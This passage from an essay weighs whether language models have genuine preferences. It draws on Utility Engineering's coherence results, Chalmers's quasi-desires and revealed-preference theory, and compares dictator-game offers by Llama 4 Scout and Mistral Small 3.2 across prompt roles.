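Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, reached a very different conclusion. They asked 23 models which of two outcomes they preferred, drawing the pairs from a set of 500 that included receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the right to own property. If the choices were random, a quarter of all sets of three outcomes would form a cycle, in which the model prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*. In the largest models, fewer than 1% did.

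Mazeika and colleagues also checked whether a single scale of values could predict the choices. They gave each outcome an average value *μ* and a spread *σ*, so that the probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

*P*(*x* over *y*) = Φ[(*μ<sub>x</sub>* − *μ<sub>y</sub>*) / √(*σ<sub>x</sub>*² + *σ<sub>y</sub>*²)]

where Φ turns a distance into a probability using the normal curve. If *x* is worth 1 point more than *y* on average and both spreads are 0.5, the model should choose *x* about 92% of the time. Larger models fitted such a scale better, and Mazeika and colleagues conclude that they have value systems in a meaningful sense.

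The two findings conflict less than they seem to. Mazeika and colleagues asked every question in both orders and combined the answers, so a model that always picks the first option comes out as indifferent. The kind of instability that Khan and colleagues measured therefore shows up as a weak preference rather than a contradiction. The models in the original study also had to choose A or B. When Khan and colleagues let a model say that it was indifferent, some of the broader findings did not replicate, so some of the original preferences may have existed only because the model had to name one.

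A deeper problem with using coherence as the test is that a character the model is playing can have coherent preferences too. Ebenezer Scrooge's preferences are coherent, so a model that played him well would produce very few preference cycles. *Utility Engineering* questions the model in one unspecified role. Its results show that the preferences expressed in that role are orderly, but not whether they would stay the same if the role changed.

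However, requiring a model to give the same answer after every change to the prompt would be too strict. People also react to irrelevant details, and players in dictator games give less when the rules allow them to take money. By this standard, hardly anyone would have preferences about giving. A change of role is often relevant, too, and an actor who plays Scrooge can still be generous. A human-subject prompt is a question about what people do, so a different answer to it can't refute a preference the model shows when it answers as itself.

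The position is more convincing if it requires the answer to stay the same only under changes that don't alter the question, such as changes to the order of the options, the name of the currency or the way the game refers to the players. The answer could still change when the model is told to play somebody else or to pursue somebody else's goal. Gemini 2.0 Flash fails even this narrower test, because it gave different amounts when the currency was called "BTC" than when it was called "Bitcoin".

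### The case for a summary of choices

Economists can avoid this dispute by using the theory of revealed preference, which goes back to Paul Samuelson. It defines a preference as whatever ranking would explain a person's choices, provided the choices are consistent enough for one to exist. This definition doesn't require the person to feel any desire. Cook and colleagues take this approach to language models. They state that models "don't actually want anything" because they aren't sentient, and then estimate the models' aversion to inequality.

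The philosopher David Chalmers argues in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* that the systems people chat with have "quasi-desires", a term that fits this approach. A system quasi-desires something if one can sensibly interpret its behaviour as desiring it, whether or not the desire is real. One can thus say that an assistant quasi-desires an equal split, and use this to predict its next gift, without settling whether it has a mind.

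Some philosophers would drop the "quasi". According to interpretationism, a system has a desire if having it best explains the system's overall behaviour. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, emphasise that this view doesn't require consciousness, so even very simple creatures could have desires. If they are right about this, Cook and colleagues need a further argument to get from "not sentient" to "doesn't want anything". An interpretationist could accept all their data and conclude that the models do want equal splits.

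Others look for more than a pattern in behaviour. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, examine whether the system represents the world internally and whether it has dispositions to act. Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing*, notes that people answer questions because they want something, and asks whether the same could be true of a chatbot. In the dictator game, an assistant that gives $50 might want the stranger to have money, or it might want to give the user an answer that sounds right. The gift is the same in both cases, so we can't tell which it wants from data on gifts alone.

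The usual objection is that it takes too little to have preferences of this kind. Chalmers concedes that even a robot vacuum cleaner with a map of the apartment quasi-desires to cover the floor. Congdon (2025), a blogger who otherwise likes the paper, adds in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* that a model's quasi-beliefs reverse as soon as a prompt tells it to play a villain. Congdon argues that something a single prompt can reverse is a prediction that depends on the context, and that calling it a psychological state adds little.

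Chalmers has a partial answer. He ascribes quasi-desires to a thread, the chain of processing steps that carries one conversation's memory forward, rather than to the model as a whole. A villain in one conversation and an assistant in another are then two quasi-agents, and neither has reversed its desires. But "the model's own preference" no longer refers to anything, because only the system in a particular conversation has quasi-desires. A researcher who runs a dictator game 100 times in separate conversations has questioned 100 quasi-agents that share a network. Chalmers's answer also doesn't help when the user tells the assistant to become a villain halfway through a conversation, since the thread continues.

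Cook and colleagues admit that their formula for the dictator game can fit almost any behaviour, so the fact that it fits the models' choices is weak evidence that the models have a stable preference. They also tested the models on a harder problem, in which an unemployed worker receives a daily benefit and must decide whether to accept a permanent job at a given wage or wait for a better offer. Taking a job that pays less than the benefit is a mistake however patient the worker is. Nearly all the models sometimes made this mistake, and the two reasoning versions of Phi 4 made it more often than the ordinary version. The researchers had to allow for random errors before they could estimate the models' patience.

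This failure helps the fourth position in one respect. A summary that fit any set of choices would be uninformative, and the job search shows that some sets of choices don't support one. Whether a preference in the economists' sense exists therefore has to be tested separately for each model and each type of decision.

### Four verdicts on one model

Llama 4 Scout's offers in Cook and colleagues' dictator game show how the positions differ in practice. The model offered 1% as an advisor, 46% when the prompt addressed it directly and 45% as "Player A". The "Player A" prompt is the closest here to a human-subject prompt, though it doesn't identify the player as human.

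| Position | Scout's own preference | What would change the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant's answer is its own | About half, the offer it makes when addressed directly | A very different offer when the prompt says that it is an AI and the recipient isn't the user |
| All answers are roles | None | Evidence that training has turned the assistant into more than a role |
| Only what survives counts | About half, for now | A large shift after a change that leaves the question the same |
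| A preference is a summary of choices | About half as a player, almost nothing as an advisor to someone who wants points | Choices too erratic for any summary to predict |

Scout's 1% when giving advice served the goal that the prompt gave Player A, so none of the positions supports the suspicion that Scout is secretly selfish and reveals it when advising. Averaging the three roles would give 31%, which is near the mean of Engel's human dictators, but Scout seldom makes such an offer. Its offers tend to be close to either nothing or half.

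Three positions support an answer of about half, but they rest on different evidence. For someone who trusts the assistant, the offer under direct address is enough, and the "Player A" result is additional support. The stricter view relies on the agreement between the two results, because the amount stayed the same when the recipient changed from the user to a stranger. The evidence is still thin. Scout's offers fell to zero when Cook and colleagues disguised the game as a currency trade, which might mean that its fairness depends on recognising a familiar game. But the disguised prompts also asked for advice on what a trader or the user should do, so they don't settle whether recognition explains the change.

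The conclusions differ more clearly for Mistral Small 3.2, which offered 6%, 29% and 51% in the same three roles. If the assistant's answer is the model's own, its preference is 29%. If only a stable answer counts, the model has shown no preference about how much to give, because changing who "you" refers to nearly doubled the offer. An economist would summarize the two playing roles separately and see nothing odd in doing so.

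The four positions also describe an assistant under orders differently. Suppose a company tells an agent based on Scout to keep every cent when it divides a refund with a supplier, and the agent obeys. On the first position, the agent is acting against its own inclination, like an employee who follows a policy she dislikes. On the second, it has been given another role to play. Someone who holds the third would want to know whether the agent returns to equal splits once the instruction is removed, and an economist would add this choice to the summary of the agent's behavior. All four positions can predict the same payments, but they differ on whether the instruction has overridden a preference. That difference matters mainly to people who think that frustrating a preference can wrong the one who has it.

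The most defensible approach combines the first and third positions by asking the assistant and accepting its answer only if it stays the same under changes that don't alter the question. The first position identifies whose answer to test, which coherence alone cannot do, and the third guards against mistaking the result of one wording for a trait. By this standard, an equal split is a plausible candidate for Scout's own preference. To confirm it, someone would have to tell Scout that it is an AI, give it a recipient other than the user, and check that it still offers half under a few dozen wordings.
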